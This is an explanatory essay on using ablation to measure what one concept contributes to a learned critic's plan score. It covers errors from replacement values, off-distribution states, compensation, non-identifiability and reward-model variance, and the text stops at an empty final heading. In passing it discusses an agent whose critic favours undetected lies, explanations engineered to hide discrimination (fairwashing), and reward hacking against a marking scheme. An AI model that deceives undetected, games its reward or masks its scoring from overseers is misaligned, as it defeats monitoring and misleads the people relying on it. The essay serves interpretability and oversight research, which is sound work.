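# Measuring what one concept contributes to a plan's value: errors from ablating it, and their remedies

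## Background: scoring a plan with and without one of its concepts

Ablation means removing part of a working system to find out what that part contributes. Neuroscientists damage or silence a region of the brain and watch what changes. Machine-learning researchers do the same with parts of neural networks, where removal takes little effort and can be undone. Ablation can also be used to study an agent that makes plans and has a component that scores how good each plan is. To measure how much one concept contributes to a plan's score, a researcher removes the concept from the agent's internal representation of the plan, gets a score for the altered version, and compares the two scores.

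The critic is the part of an agent that scores plans. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many such systems pair an actor, which picks what to do, with a critic, which estimates how well things will go. Byrnes, an AI safety research fellow at Astera, uses the word broadly in *Valence series 1. Introduction* (2023), for more or less any learning algorithm that comes to rate ideas as good or bad from the history of past rewards. A plan is a course of action as the agent represents it internally. It is made up of concepts, which are components of the agent's model of the world that can be active in many plans. The concept "paying", for example, is part of both a plan to buy coffee and a plan to settle a parking fine.

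To ablate a concept is to overwrite its activity with a value meant to stand for its absence. That value is the replacement value, or baseline. If V is the critic's score, the share of the score that the method credits to the concept, its attribution, is

attribution = V(plan) − V(plan with the concept replaced)

For example, an invented agent plans to walk to a café, drink a coffee and pay for it. Three concepts are active, each at strength 1: coffee, walking and paying. The critic multiplies their strengths by 6, −1 and −2 and adds the results, so the plan scores 3. Setting paying to 0 raises the score to 5, so the attribution of paying is 3 − 5 = −2. It is negative because paying lowers the score.

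Subtraction is unnecessary for this agent, since anyone can read the −2 directly from the critic. In a large trained network, a concept may be a pattern across thousands of units and the critic is rarely a short sum, so subtraction seems like the practical method. However, while the critic computes V(plan) in normal operation, the other score is for a plan that the researcher constructed.

### How a brain-like agent scores its thoughts

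Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), AI that would run on learning principles similar to those of the human brain. He starts by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to a neural network that acquires its abilities from experience during the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hard-wired by the genes. It supplies the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

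Thinking then runs in a loop. A thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought. Byrnes uses "thought" broadly for whatever a person is planning, seeing, remembering or attempting, so a plan is one kind of thought. The thought assessors are learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, and each uses the thought generator's activity to predict one signal. For example, when a person thinks of eating candy right now, one assessor predicts a sweet taste from the thought alone. Together, the predictions form a scorecard. The steering subsystem can't process concepts such as cafés or tax law, but it can use the scorecard, which it combines with its own information about pain, hunger and so on into a single number.

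That number is valence, and it determines whether the thought persists. Byrnes's example is the thought "I could open the window right now". If its valence is positive, the thought persists, and the person may get up and open the window. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another.

One of the assessors forecasts valence itself. Its output, the valence guess, is the closest thing in this picture to a textbook critic. The steering subsystem usually passes the guess along unchanged. For example, someone who feels cold and climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater is not yet any warmer, but keeps climbing because the valence guess is positive and the steering subsystem has no evidence against it. Once the sweater is on, innate circuitry has direct evidence and can override the guess. It can also override a guess learned from bad experiences. When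 a salt-starved animal meets a cue that it has learned to dread but that also predicts salt, the innate circuitry can assign a positive valence despite the negative guess.

Valence belongs to thoughts, not to the actions they describe. The introduction to the Valence series describes a person with mixed feelings about the gym, who finds "I will go to the gym, thus following through on my New Year's Resolution" appealing but not "I will go to the loud and cold and smelly gym", although the trip is the same. If ablating one concept also shifts attention to the noise and the cold, the measured difference in valence reflects both changes.

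### Why anyone would want the value of a single concept

A plan's score does not show what produced it. In Byrnes's account, credit is assigned by a crude rule that gives it to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives. A person who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to think more highly of hard work, or of a pair of lucky underwear. Either change would raise the score of a plan to enter next year's competition, so telling them apart would require examining how the score was produced.

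With an AI, the difference can affect safety. Suppose developers reward an agent for honesty. Its critic may come to favour plans that involve telling the truth, or plans that involve not getting caught in a lie. These two critics rank plans the same way as long as the developers catch every lie, but differently once the agent could tell a lie that nobody would detect. A researcher who could measure the value of each concept separately might find out which critic the agent has before that happens.

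Byrnes has also sketched an alignment plan that depends on such readings, though he rates it as mediocre. Developers would find the activity in the agent's world-model that corresponds to "human flourishing" and set its valence very high. They could find it by showing the agent videos and noting which activity appears when a character says the phrase. Byrnes concedes that this might instead pick out the activity for "person saying the words 'human flourishing'", and proposes also checking when the activity appears and what it connects to.

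He also suggests the easier option of building extra assessors into the agent purely for monitoring, perhaps one for each of the 30,000 or so words in the dictionary. Each would detect whether the current thought relates to its word, such as "aardvark" or "abacus". He calls this "ersatz interpretability", which is a fair label because such an assessor can detect that paying is part of the plan, but not whether the paying raises or lowers the plan's score. Attribution is meant to measure that effect.

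### The claim that valence adds up

Ablation would be a simple business if the critic were a sum, as it is in the café example, and Byrnes thinks that something like this holds in the brain. In *Valence series 2. Valence & Normativity* he proposes, as a simple and "not-too-unrealistic" model, that thoughts consist of many small interlocking pieces and that valence is linearly additive over them. Imagine a teddy bear on your bed. The valence of that thought would be a weighted average of your valences for this particular teddy bear, for teddy bears in general, for things on your bed, for fuzzy things, and so on. The weights depend on exactly how you are thinking about it. In symbols, with v for the valence of a piece and w for its weight in the thought:

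V(thought) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

If a plan's score were exactly a weighted sum of its concepts, and removing one concept left the other weights unchanged, then setting a concept to zero would lower the score by that concept's term. One measurement would then be enough for every plan that involves the concept to the same degree.

The second "if" matters because Byrnes speaks of both a sum and a weighted average, and ablation affects them differently. In a true average, removing one concept gives the others more weight. If the café plan's three concepts have valences of 6, −1 and 0, so that paying is now neutral, their average is about 1.7. Without paying, the average is 2.5. Paying therefore gets an attribution of about −0.8, even though it is neutral, because including it reduced coffee's weight in the average.

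On this account, a concept's valence is a rule of thumb. To like the moon is to have a valence function that raises the valence of a thought when the moon concept is active in it. Byrnes argues that this valence is not a judgement about anything in particular, because the moon is neither an action nor a state of affairs that one could bring about, but that it contributes to judgements about plans. From even a perfect attribution, a researcher would learn how strongly a learned rule of thumb affects the valence of one plan, but not what the agent would endorse.

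*Valence & Normativity* raises an obvious objection to its own claim of additivity. To think "I will fight against X", a brain has to activate its concept of X, so under additivity, disliking X should make the thought less attractive. Instead, the more a person dislikes X, the more attractive the thought becomes. The same problem arises with "X is about to end", "X is false", and "my hated outgroup is really into X". Ablating a disliked X may well give it a positive attribution in a plan to fight X and a negative one in a plan to have dinner with X.

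One of Byrnes's answers is that the fighter's thought contains a different concept, X as the target of righteous indignation, which has positive valence even though plain X has negative valence. The thought's value is then still the sum of its concepts' valences. A commenter on the post objected that Byrnes had met a counterexample by constructing a new family of concepts that happened to fit the linear model. The commenter called this post hoc and possibly ad hoc, and found little reason in the post to expect that such a family will always exist. They said the post needed some account of how a person comes to have one privileged set of concepts that explains their valences. Another reader suggested that the brain might learn a function in which the value of fighting X rises as the value of liking X falls, with no sum involved.

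Byrnes replied that the scepticism was reasonable, since he had deliberately left the claim unjustified. He said that little else in the series depends on it, apart from a discussion of brainstorming, and that he would bet on the weaker claim that valence is approximately linear under certain circumstances. He would not discuss where the concepts come from until somebody else published a correct model of concepts in the cortex, because he would rather such knowledge arrived later than sooner. This is a principled reason given his worries about brain-like AGI, but it does not answer the objection.

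In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage and narrowed the claim. He now holds that the valence guess, the learned forecast, is roughly linear, but that actual valence is linear only while the steering subsystem defers to the guess. When an innate drive overrides the guess, "all bets are off", and one has to study how that drive works. He attributes the pleasure of imagining an enemy's defeat to such overrides. He treats thoughts about the absence of something bad separately. A person who thinks "I'm gonna avoid traffic" is probably picturing clear roads, which are good in themselves, so the thought's appeal needs no special explanation. The person may instead be flipping between picturing the jam and dismissing it, with a feeling of relief that probably involves innate drives again. He is not sure of all the details.

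Under the revision, a researcher who hopes for additivity should take readings from the valence guess, before any override has acted on it. The revision also makes the claim harder to test from outside, because anyone who finds a thought whose appeal isn't the sum of its parts can now attribute the mismatch to an override. Byrnes says that he feels strongly about the linearity of the guess "for various neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons", but he does not set them out there. The commenter's complaint also still applies to the guess, because nobody has specified which items are being summed.

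### Doubts about looking inside

All of this assumes that researchers can find a concept in a trained system. That is a task for interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent and do. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (2026), Byrnes cautions against regarding interpretability as a silver bullet for brain-like AGI, as a number of people he has met do. Given enough time, people might be able to understand any given entry in the agent's vast unlabelled world-model. They also might not, just as nobody could put into words the thousands of learned heuristics that a charismatic salesperson uses. Even if they can, there are millions of entries, and the agent keeps learning as it runs. Its developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it afresh, and they may lose out to a more careless firm that lets its own agent run at full speed.

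These doubts apply fairly strongly to ablation, because each attribution requires at least one extra scoring, covers only one concept in one plan, and describes the critic only as it was at the time of scoring. Byrnes accepts interpretability as one component of a safety plan. He considers it a distraction to ask whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to interpret than a language model, because the same four problems would need solving either way.

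No brain-like AGI of the kind Byrnes describes exists, so the evidence on how well ablating a concept works comes from language models, reward models (networks that learn to score a language model's answers, and so are a kind of critic), other neural networks, and the brains of animals and people. Like such an AGI, these systems have a learned component that still returns a number when its input is altered, which is what causes the method's errors.

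### Three sources of error

The café plan shows how that number can mislead. One reason is that it depends on the replacement value. Setting paying to 0 gave an attribution of −2. A researcher might instead use the concept's average strength across all the agent's plans, say 0.5, on the grounds that it represents an ordinary amount of paying. The altered plan then scores 4 and the attribution is −1, even though the critic has not changed.

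An off-distribution state is an internal state unlike any that arose while the critic was learning. If the agent has always paid for its coffee, then coffee without paying is such a state. The critic still scores it, but no reward has ever corrected that score. The score can be wrong even if the critic is additive, since multipliers of 4 for coffee and 0 for paying would have fitted the past plans equally well. Byrnes lists some signs a monitor might use to detect that an agent has entered such a state, including unusually uncertain forecasts from the assessors.

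The last source of error is compensation, also called self-repair. When a researcher removes one component of a network, the components downstream receive different inputs, and some of them may take over part of its job. For example, a neighbouring concept, "spending", might become active when "paying" is removed and lower the score by one point. Even with "paying" set to exactly 0, as in the original measurement, the altered plan would then score 4 instead of 5, and the attribution would be −1. The average replacement also gave −1, so the researcher cannot tell from the attribution alone which error produced it.

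## State what the measured difference should describe

The café agent's critic was a known sum, so the correct attribution for paying was −2. When a critic has learned from experience, "what paying contributes" can mean several things, each with its own correct number. Unless the researcher chooses one meaning before measuring, nobody can tell whether a result is wrong or is the correct number for a different meaning.

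Take an agent whose plans involve two concepts, cake (C) and paying (P), each either active (1) or inactive (0). Half of its training plans had both and half had neither. The reward source, meaning whatever issues rewards during training, gives +8 for cake and −3 for paying, so a plan with both earns 5 and a plan with neither earns 0. The critic learned from those totals alone and never met one concept without the other. Many critics fit this history, including these two:

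plain critic: V = 2.5C + 2.5P

gated critic: V = 2.5C + 2.5P − 10 max(0, C − P)

The extra term in the gated critic subtracts 10 if a plan has cake without paying and is zero otherwise, so it works like a strong aversion to theft.

| Plan | Met in training? | Reward source | Plain critic | Gated critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake and paying | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake without paying | No | 8 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
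| Paying without cake | No | −3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

### Three questions about paying

To measure what paying contributes to the plan that has both concepts, a researcher can silence the paying signal, leave cake at 1 and record how far the critic's score falls. The plain critic's score falls from 5 to 2.5, an attribution of 2.5. The gated critic's score falls from 5 to −7.5, an attribution of 12.5. Both attributions are right, because the critics are different functions that agree on everything the agent has experienced.

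The researcher could instead compare the plan with plans the agent has experienced that didn't include paying. Those plans also lacked cake and scored 0, so the difference is 5 for either critic. This correctly describes the agent's history, but it doesn't separate the effect of the missing payment from that of the missing cake.

The researcher might instead want to know how paying changes the reward. The reward source would give 8 for cake without paying, so the answer is 5 − 8 = −3. This can't be recovered from the critic because, as with the café agent, training fixed only the total for the pair. An additive critic could give paying a weight of −3, 0 or 40 and adjust cake's weight to match. Someone who ablates paying in the plain critic and gets +2.5 would be wrong to conclude that paying raises the reward. Finding the −3 requires querying the reward source directly or letting the agent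 try getting cake without paying.

*FADO* (2026), a machine-learning paper, makes a similar distinction between predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model relies on, and causal attribution, which identifies the features to change in the world. Its method trains a neural network on simulated datasets with known causal effects so that it can estimate such effects from a new dataset. This would not help much here, because a dataset in which cake and paying always occur together has no information that separates their effects. The estimate would depend on which simulations the network had trained on.

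### Direct and total effects

Causal inference has names for some of these quantities. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the total effect of a variable as the change in an outcome when someone sets that variable from outside and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change when all other factors stay fixed. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the total effect combines a harm with a protection. The direct effect is only the pill's own biological effect on thrombosis, which doesn't depend on how likely a woman is to become pregnant.

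Silencing paying while cake stays at 1 measures a direct effect. Pearl warns that in a non-linear system, the direct effect depends on the values at which the other variables are held. The gated critic is non-linear, and paying adds 12.5 to its output when cake is held at 1 but only 2.5 when cake is held at 0. Pearl therefore distinguishes the controlled direct effect, where the investigator sets the other variables, from the natural direct effect, where they keep the values they already had. For example, a drug might work for a patient only with aspirin, which the patient takes only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. Ablation in an existing plan measures the natural direct effect, since cake keeps the value it has in that plan. The 12.5 therefore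 applies only to plans with cake.

The total effect depends on how the agent constructs its plans. If paying leads to cake in the agent's world-model, then removing the payment and letting the plan adjust removes the cake too, and the total effect is 5. If both concepts follow from an earlier decision to visit the bakery, intervening to remove the payment leaves the cake in the plan, and the total effect equals the direct effect. The comparison with past plans gives 5 in both cases, so it matches the total effect only when the cake depends on paying. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) aims to credit each feature with both its direct and indirect effects, but it models the features with a graph of which ones influence which. To apply this to an agent's concepts, someone would first have to find that graph.

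### Changing a fact, or its causes as well

"What would the score have been if the plan had lacked paying?" is a counterfactual question, and philosophers have long known that such questions are ambiguous. David Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) illustrates this with a borrowed story about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help.

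Lewis calls the second line of reasoning back-tracking. He accepts it in some contexts, but says that people ordinarily hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. On his account, a counterfactual is about the possible worlds most similar to ours. These can include a world with one "tiny miracle", a small local breach of the laws of nature such as a few extra neurons firing in somebody's brain, if the miracle lets a long stretch of that world's history match ours exactly.

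Pearl's version replaces the miracle with an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes removing every arrow leading into the variable, resetting its value and then updating whatever depends on it. Silencing a concept in a network is an intervention in almost exactly this sense. Silencing the payment removes it without a reason and leaves the cake and the critic's equation in place.

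In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) worked out the corresponding mathematics for backtracking, which keeps the causal laws intact and changes the background conditions instead, preferably by a little. In their example, Y equals X plus a background term, and Z equals X plus Y plus another background term. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms are 1 and −1. If an intervention had set Y to 3, X would still be 1 and Z would be 3. Backtracking gives no single answer for Y = 3. Z would be 3 if Y's background term rose to 2, 4 if X rose to 2, and 3.5 if the two shared the change equally. To choose among these, one has to say which background changes count as small.

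The bakery case is simpler because one decision sets both concepts. A plan without paying must come from a decision not to go, so it has no cake either and scores 0. The difference is 5, the same as in the comparison with past plans. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that if two causal models give every variable the same value under every background condition, every backtracking question has the same answer in both. The plain and gated critics meet this condition as long as the bakery decision controls both concepts, so we can't distinguish them with any backtracking question, although we can with a single intervention.

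Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend the backtracking reading for diagnosis, when someone wants to know how a different result would most likely have come about, and the intervention reading for working out what an action would do. They also cite psychological experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about a counterfactual's causes than when asked about its effects. Two researchers who ask what would happen "without paying" may therefore mean different quantities.

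### True to the model or true to the data

The same disagreement exists in feature attribution, which divides a machine learning model's output among its inputs. Much of this work uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, we add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each input raises the output when it is added. The model can't run with inputs missing, so those not yet added need substitute values. The interventional method draws these values without regard to the inputs already added, while the observational method draws values that fit them.

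*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued for the interventional method with an example much like the bakery. Two binary inputs are always equal, each value occurs half the time, and the algorithm outputs the first input. When both are 1, the observational method gives the second input a Shapley value of 1/4, although the algorithm never uses it. The interventional method gives it 0. A critic V = 5C would be the same case multiplied by five, with paying as the unused input. Janzing and colleagues say the thing to explain is the program, whose inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

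In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state this as the Dummy axiom, which gives zero credit to an input that never changes the output. They found that the observational method violated the axiom in practice. It gave non-zero credit to all seven inputs that their ten-input linear model of diabetes progression did not use.

A measured difference of zero can also be misleading. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional Shapley value for sex dropped to zero. Frye and colleagues conclude that if the first network was biased, so is the second,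 because other inputs can carry the information that sex used to supply. Observational values track that information, and they stayed similar between the two networks. By construction, they are identical for any two models that agree on the data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application. When a bank rejects a loan applicant, the explanation should describe the bank's model. They trained a model on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. In biology, their other case, the model is only a means of learning about nature. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and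 simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because the model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and ignored the rest, while the observational method spread credit across the group. A different type of model, which spreads credit by itself, did about as well and took seconds to fit instead of hours.

Being "true to the data" does not lead to the reward source's +8 and −3, although the phrase sounds as though it might.

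The observational method credits cake and paying with 1.25 each under both critics, measured from the average score of 2.5. The interventional method credits paying with 1.25 under the plain critic and 3.75 under the gated one, so neither method gives paying a value near −3. Spreading credit helped with the genes because a shortlist for further testing should include every plausible candidate, but it can't show that one of two inseparable concepts lowers the plan's value.

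Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticize both methods, although two of them had co-written the paper with Janzing. Interventional values are sensitive to how a model behaves far from its data, and observational values depend too heavily on which inputs occur together. As a compromise, they intervene but evaluate the model only where data exist. In the bakery case, that leaves only two plans to evaluate, so there is no way to change paying alone.

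### Matching the question to the purpose

Suppose the agent's card fails while the baker is out, so it can either take the cake or go without. The plain critic scores theft at 2.5 and going without at 0, so its agent takes the cake. The gated critic scores theft at −7.5, so its agent leaves the cake. A researcher who wants to predict this choice needs an attribution that is true to the model, because the two agents have identical histories. The same applies to the agent rewarded for honesty, where the researcher needs to know how the critic scores a lie that nobody would detect.

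An attribution that is true to the data is useful for finding hidden proxies. A critic's score might not depend on the concept "deceiving" but might rise with another concept that accompanied it in every training plan. Ablating "deceiving" would produce a difference of 0, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent's scores have nothing to do with deception. Comparing plans the agent has experienced would reveal the link, but would not predict what the agent does when the two concepts no longer occur together.

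Developers who are choosing a training process may care less about one critic than about the range of critics the process produces. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. They found unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their remedy is to average over 25 or more retrained models and report ties where the inputs are interchangeable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that attributions also differ greatly between tree, linear and neural models that predict equally well and learn from the same split of the data. An average over many critics describes the training process fairly, but a deployed agent acts on only one of them.

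The reward source's −3 matters most for an agent that keeps learning, as Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do. When the plain agent takes the unattended cake, it earns 8 rather than the 2.5 its critic predicted, and the critic begins to learn that theft earns more reward than buying. The gated agent leaves the cake and earns nothing, so it gets no such correction. Its aversion to theft could last indefinitely, even though the reward source never penalised theft.

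## Check whether the critic ever learned to score the altered plan

To measure how far the score falls when paying is ablated and cake stays at 1, a researcher needs the critic's score for cake without paying. The bakery agent never had that plan in training, so neither the plain critic's score of 2.5 nor the gated critic's −7.5 is based on experience.

Before ablating anything, a researcher with access to the training record can check for this by counting the plans that had cake but no payment. If there were thousands, rewards have had a chance to correct the critic's score for such plans. If there were none, both the score and the attribution depend on something other than reward. Real plans contain too many concepts for exact matches, so the researcher has to check whether training included plans that were similar in the ways that affect the critic's score.

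### Why removing one concept leads outside training

Concepts usually occur together for a reason. An agent that buys cake has to pay for it, so the concepts of cake and paying tend to appear together, and removing one produces a combination that never arose in the agent's ordinary experience.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They study patching, which overwrites part of a network's internal state with the same part of another state. Ablating paying is a case of patching, since the 0 could have been copied from the plan with neither concept. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so well outside the disc, even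 though each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally.

They prove that every such swap stays within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. For any chosen combination, each coordinate's value appears in some natural state. We can start with the state that has the chosen first coordinate, copy in the second coordinate from the state that has the chosen second value, and continue until we have built the whole combination. If no swap ever leaves the set, this combination must be in it. The bakery agent would need all four combinations of cake and paying, and it had two. Twenty on-off concepts would require 1,048,576 plans. When combinations are missing, the theorem guarantees only that some swap leaves the set, so a particular ablation may still produce a familiar plan.

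Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in language models for three common methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of states. Another rebuilds a state with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state as a combination of a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the state carry a given variable and swaps the values along those directions. They measured the shift as the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states, minus the same distance between natural states. This distance is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods moved states away from the natural ones, including the autoencoder, which isn't meant to remove anything when it rebuilds a state. A researcher who ablates one learned feature and then rebuilds the state may therefore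 also be measuring the effect of the rebuilding.

### Training leaves the missing score open

The plain and gated critics belong to an infinite family:

V = 2.5C + 2.5P − k max(0, C − P)

In both training plans C equals P, so the last term is zero whatever k is, and every critic in the family scores the plans correctly at 5 and 0. For cake without paying, the score is 2.5 − k. The attribution of paying is therefore

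5 − (2.5 − k) = 2.5 + k

Setting k to 0 gives the plain critic, and setting it to 10 gives the gated one. Paying has an attribution of 0 when k = −2.5 and −3 when k = −5.5. The second value matches the reward source, but only by luck. A critic with a perfect training record can give paying any attribution at all.

The same argument works for any critic V, any training plan x and any altered plan x′ that never occurred in training. For any number a, we can build a second critic that agrees with V everywhere except at x′, where its score is V(x) − a. The two critics score every training plan identically, and the second has an attribution of exactly a.

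A real network can't easily change its score at one isolated point, but even a smooth model can change how it behaves off the data while keeping its scores on the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) assumes that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. It considers explanations made of slopes, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. For any model with bounded slopes and any target explanation, it proves that another model agrees with the first on all the data and has slopes close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared error is at most d/D. If the data vary in 10 directions out of 1,000, that is 0.01, because the data determine the slopes only along the surface and leave the other 990 directions free.

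Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, so gender looks negligible even though the bank discriminates as much as before.

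This bank set out to deceive, which developers don't do in ordinary training. The proofs therefore don't establish which of the possible critics a developer is likely to get, but we can work that out for a linear critic.

### A linear critic has the same gap

Let the critic be V = aC + bP. As before, training requires only that a + b = 5, and the attribution of paying is b.

A linear critic has no term like max(0, C − P), so it can't have a special response to theft that no training plan ever triggered. If Byrnes is right that the valence guess is roughly linear, a brain-like agent is unlikely to have a gated critic. Ablation would then measure b correctly, but b could still have almost any value.

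The training procedure determines b. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its input. Because cake and paying always have the same activity, their weights always change by the same amount. If both start at 0, both end at 2.5. Of all the pairs that add up to 5, this one has the smallest sum of squares, 12.5, compared with 73 for 8 and −3. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (2025) shows that this least-norm solution gives two perfectly correlated inputs with true weights b₁ and b₂ a weight of (b₁ + b₂)/2 each, which here is (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. The agent had no experience that bears on how to divide the 5, so the equal split is not evidence that cake and paying matter equally.

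The starting weights also matter. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the fit closest to where it started, which is the least-norm fit only if it started at zero. If the weights start at 4 and −2, they need to gain 3 in total, so they end at 5.5 and −0.5. Paying now then has a negative attribution, although the agent had the same plans and rewards. A different algorithm can also lead to a different solution, according to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018).

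A few exceptional plans can teach the critic the correct weights, but only if the rewards are precise. Suppose that the agent once got a discount, so cake was at 1 and paying at 0.9. The reward source's true value for this plan is 8 − 2.7 = 5.3, and a critic that fits it exactly gets the correct weight of −3 for paying. If noise raises the reward to 5.8, the weight for paying becomes −8 and the weight for cake becomes 13. If noise lowers the reward to 4.8, the weights are 2 and 3. Half a point of noise moves the attribution by five points because the critic estimates the effect of a whole payment from a tenth of one. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) describes the same instability, in which two strongly correlated features can get large weights of opposite sign.

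### Reward models that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Reward models usually start as language models, so their starting weights are far from zero. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting model survives reward training. They trained one reward model from Meta's Llama and another from Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. Each then scored every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model gave higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success", and the Gemma-based model to words about communion, such as "love".

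Training the two models on about 77,000 human preferences narrowed the gap between them at first, but the gap levelled off about a third of the way through training. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate it, and even those did not close the gap between either model and a third one based on Qwen. One-word answers are presumably rare in preference data, which would explain why the data corrected these scores so slowly. An attribution for "freedom" in such a model could partly measure what Llama had learned before it was trained to judge answers.

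A reward model's scores can depend even on the random seeds used to train it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose differently more than half the time. Their disagreements grew as a language model was trained against one of them and its outputs moved away from the original data. A researcher who ablates a concept in just one of the 25 models can't tell from its accuracy whether the other 24 would give a similar attribution.

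### How wrong critics are about what they haven't seen

Disagreement shows that some of the critics must be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem in offline training, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how errors arise and spread there. The critic Q learns to match a target,

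y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ ranges over the actions available in it, and γ discounts the future. Suppose walking to the bakery earns nothing, buying a cake there is worth 5, and γ is 0.9. The target for walking is then 4.5. But suppose that the bakery also has a plastic display cake, which nobody in the record ever bought, and the critic wrongly values buying it at 9. The maximum picks out the 9, and the target for walking rises to 8.1. An error about an action that nobody took has now corrupted the value of one that people took every day.

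Fujimoto and colleagues studied this problem in 2019, and Kumar and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning as a remedy in 2020. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as penalising the critic's values for actions outside the data. *SMAC* (2026) still calls errors in value estimation the main problem that offline methods try to overcome.

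*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) finds the worst errors outside the convex hull of the training actions, which is the set of all mixtures of those actions. Nothing constrains the critic outside the hull, and its errors there can grow without limit. Layer normalisation, a common technique for keeping a network's activity within bounds, did not reliably prevent this. In the bakery, every mixture of the two training plans has equal amounts of cake and paying, so cake without paying is outside the hull.

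These overestimates don't transfer directly to ablation, because they come from taking a maximum, which selects whichever action the critic overrates most. A researcher who ablates the concept of paying isn't searching for a high score, so the critic's error can be too high or too low. If training has led the critic to give low scores to anything unfamiliar, removing almost any concept may lower the score, making almost every concept seem to improve plans. The gated critic, for example, gives 12.5 for a payment that the reward source counts as a cost.

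The same caution applies to evidence from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions against a written marking scheme. Its score under the scheme kept rising, to 72%, while its score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. But the marking scheme wasn't a trained critic, and training pushed the language model towards the scheme's weaknesses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a trained reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses that contain apologies.

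Frye and colleagues tested for errors in the attributions themselves, using data for which they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features had the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. Frye and colleagues then computed Shapley values by the interventional method. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to the first five features. The method failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. It mixes features from different points, which creates the kind of contradictions the detector is built to detect, so the substitutions themselves produced outliers.

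### Pathways that only the altered state uses

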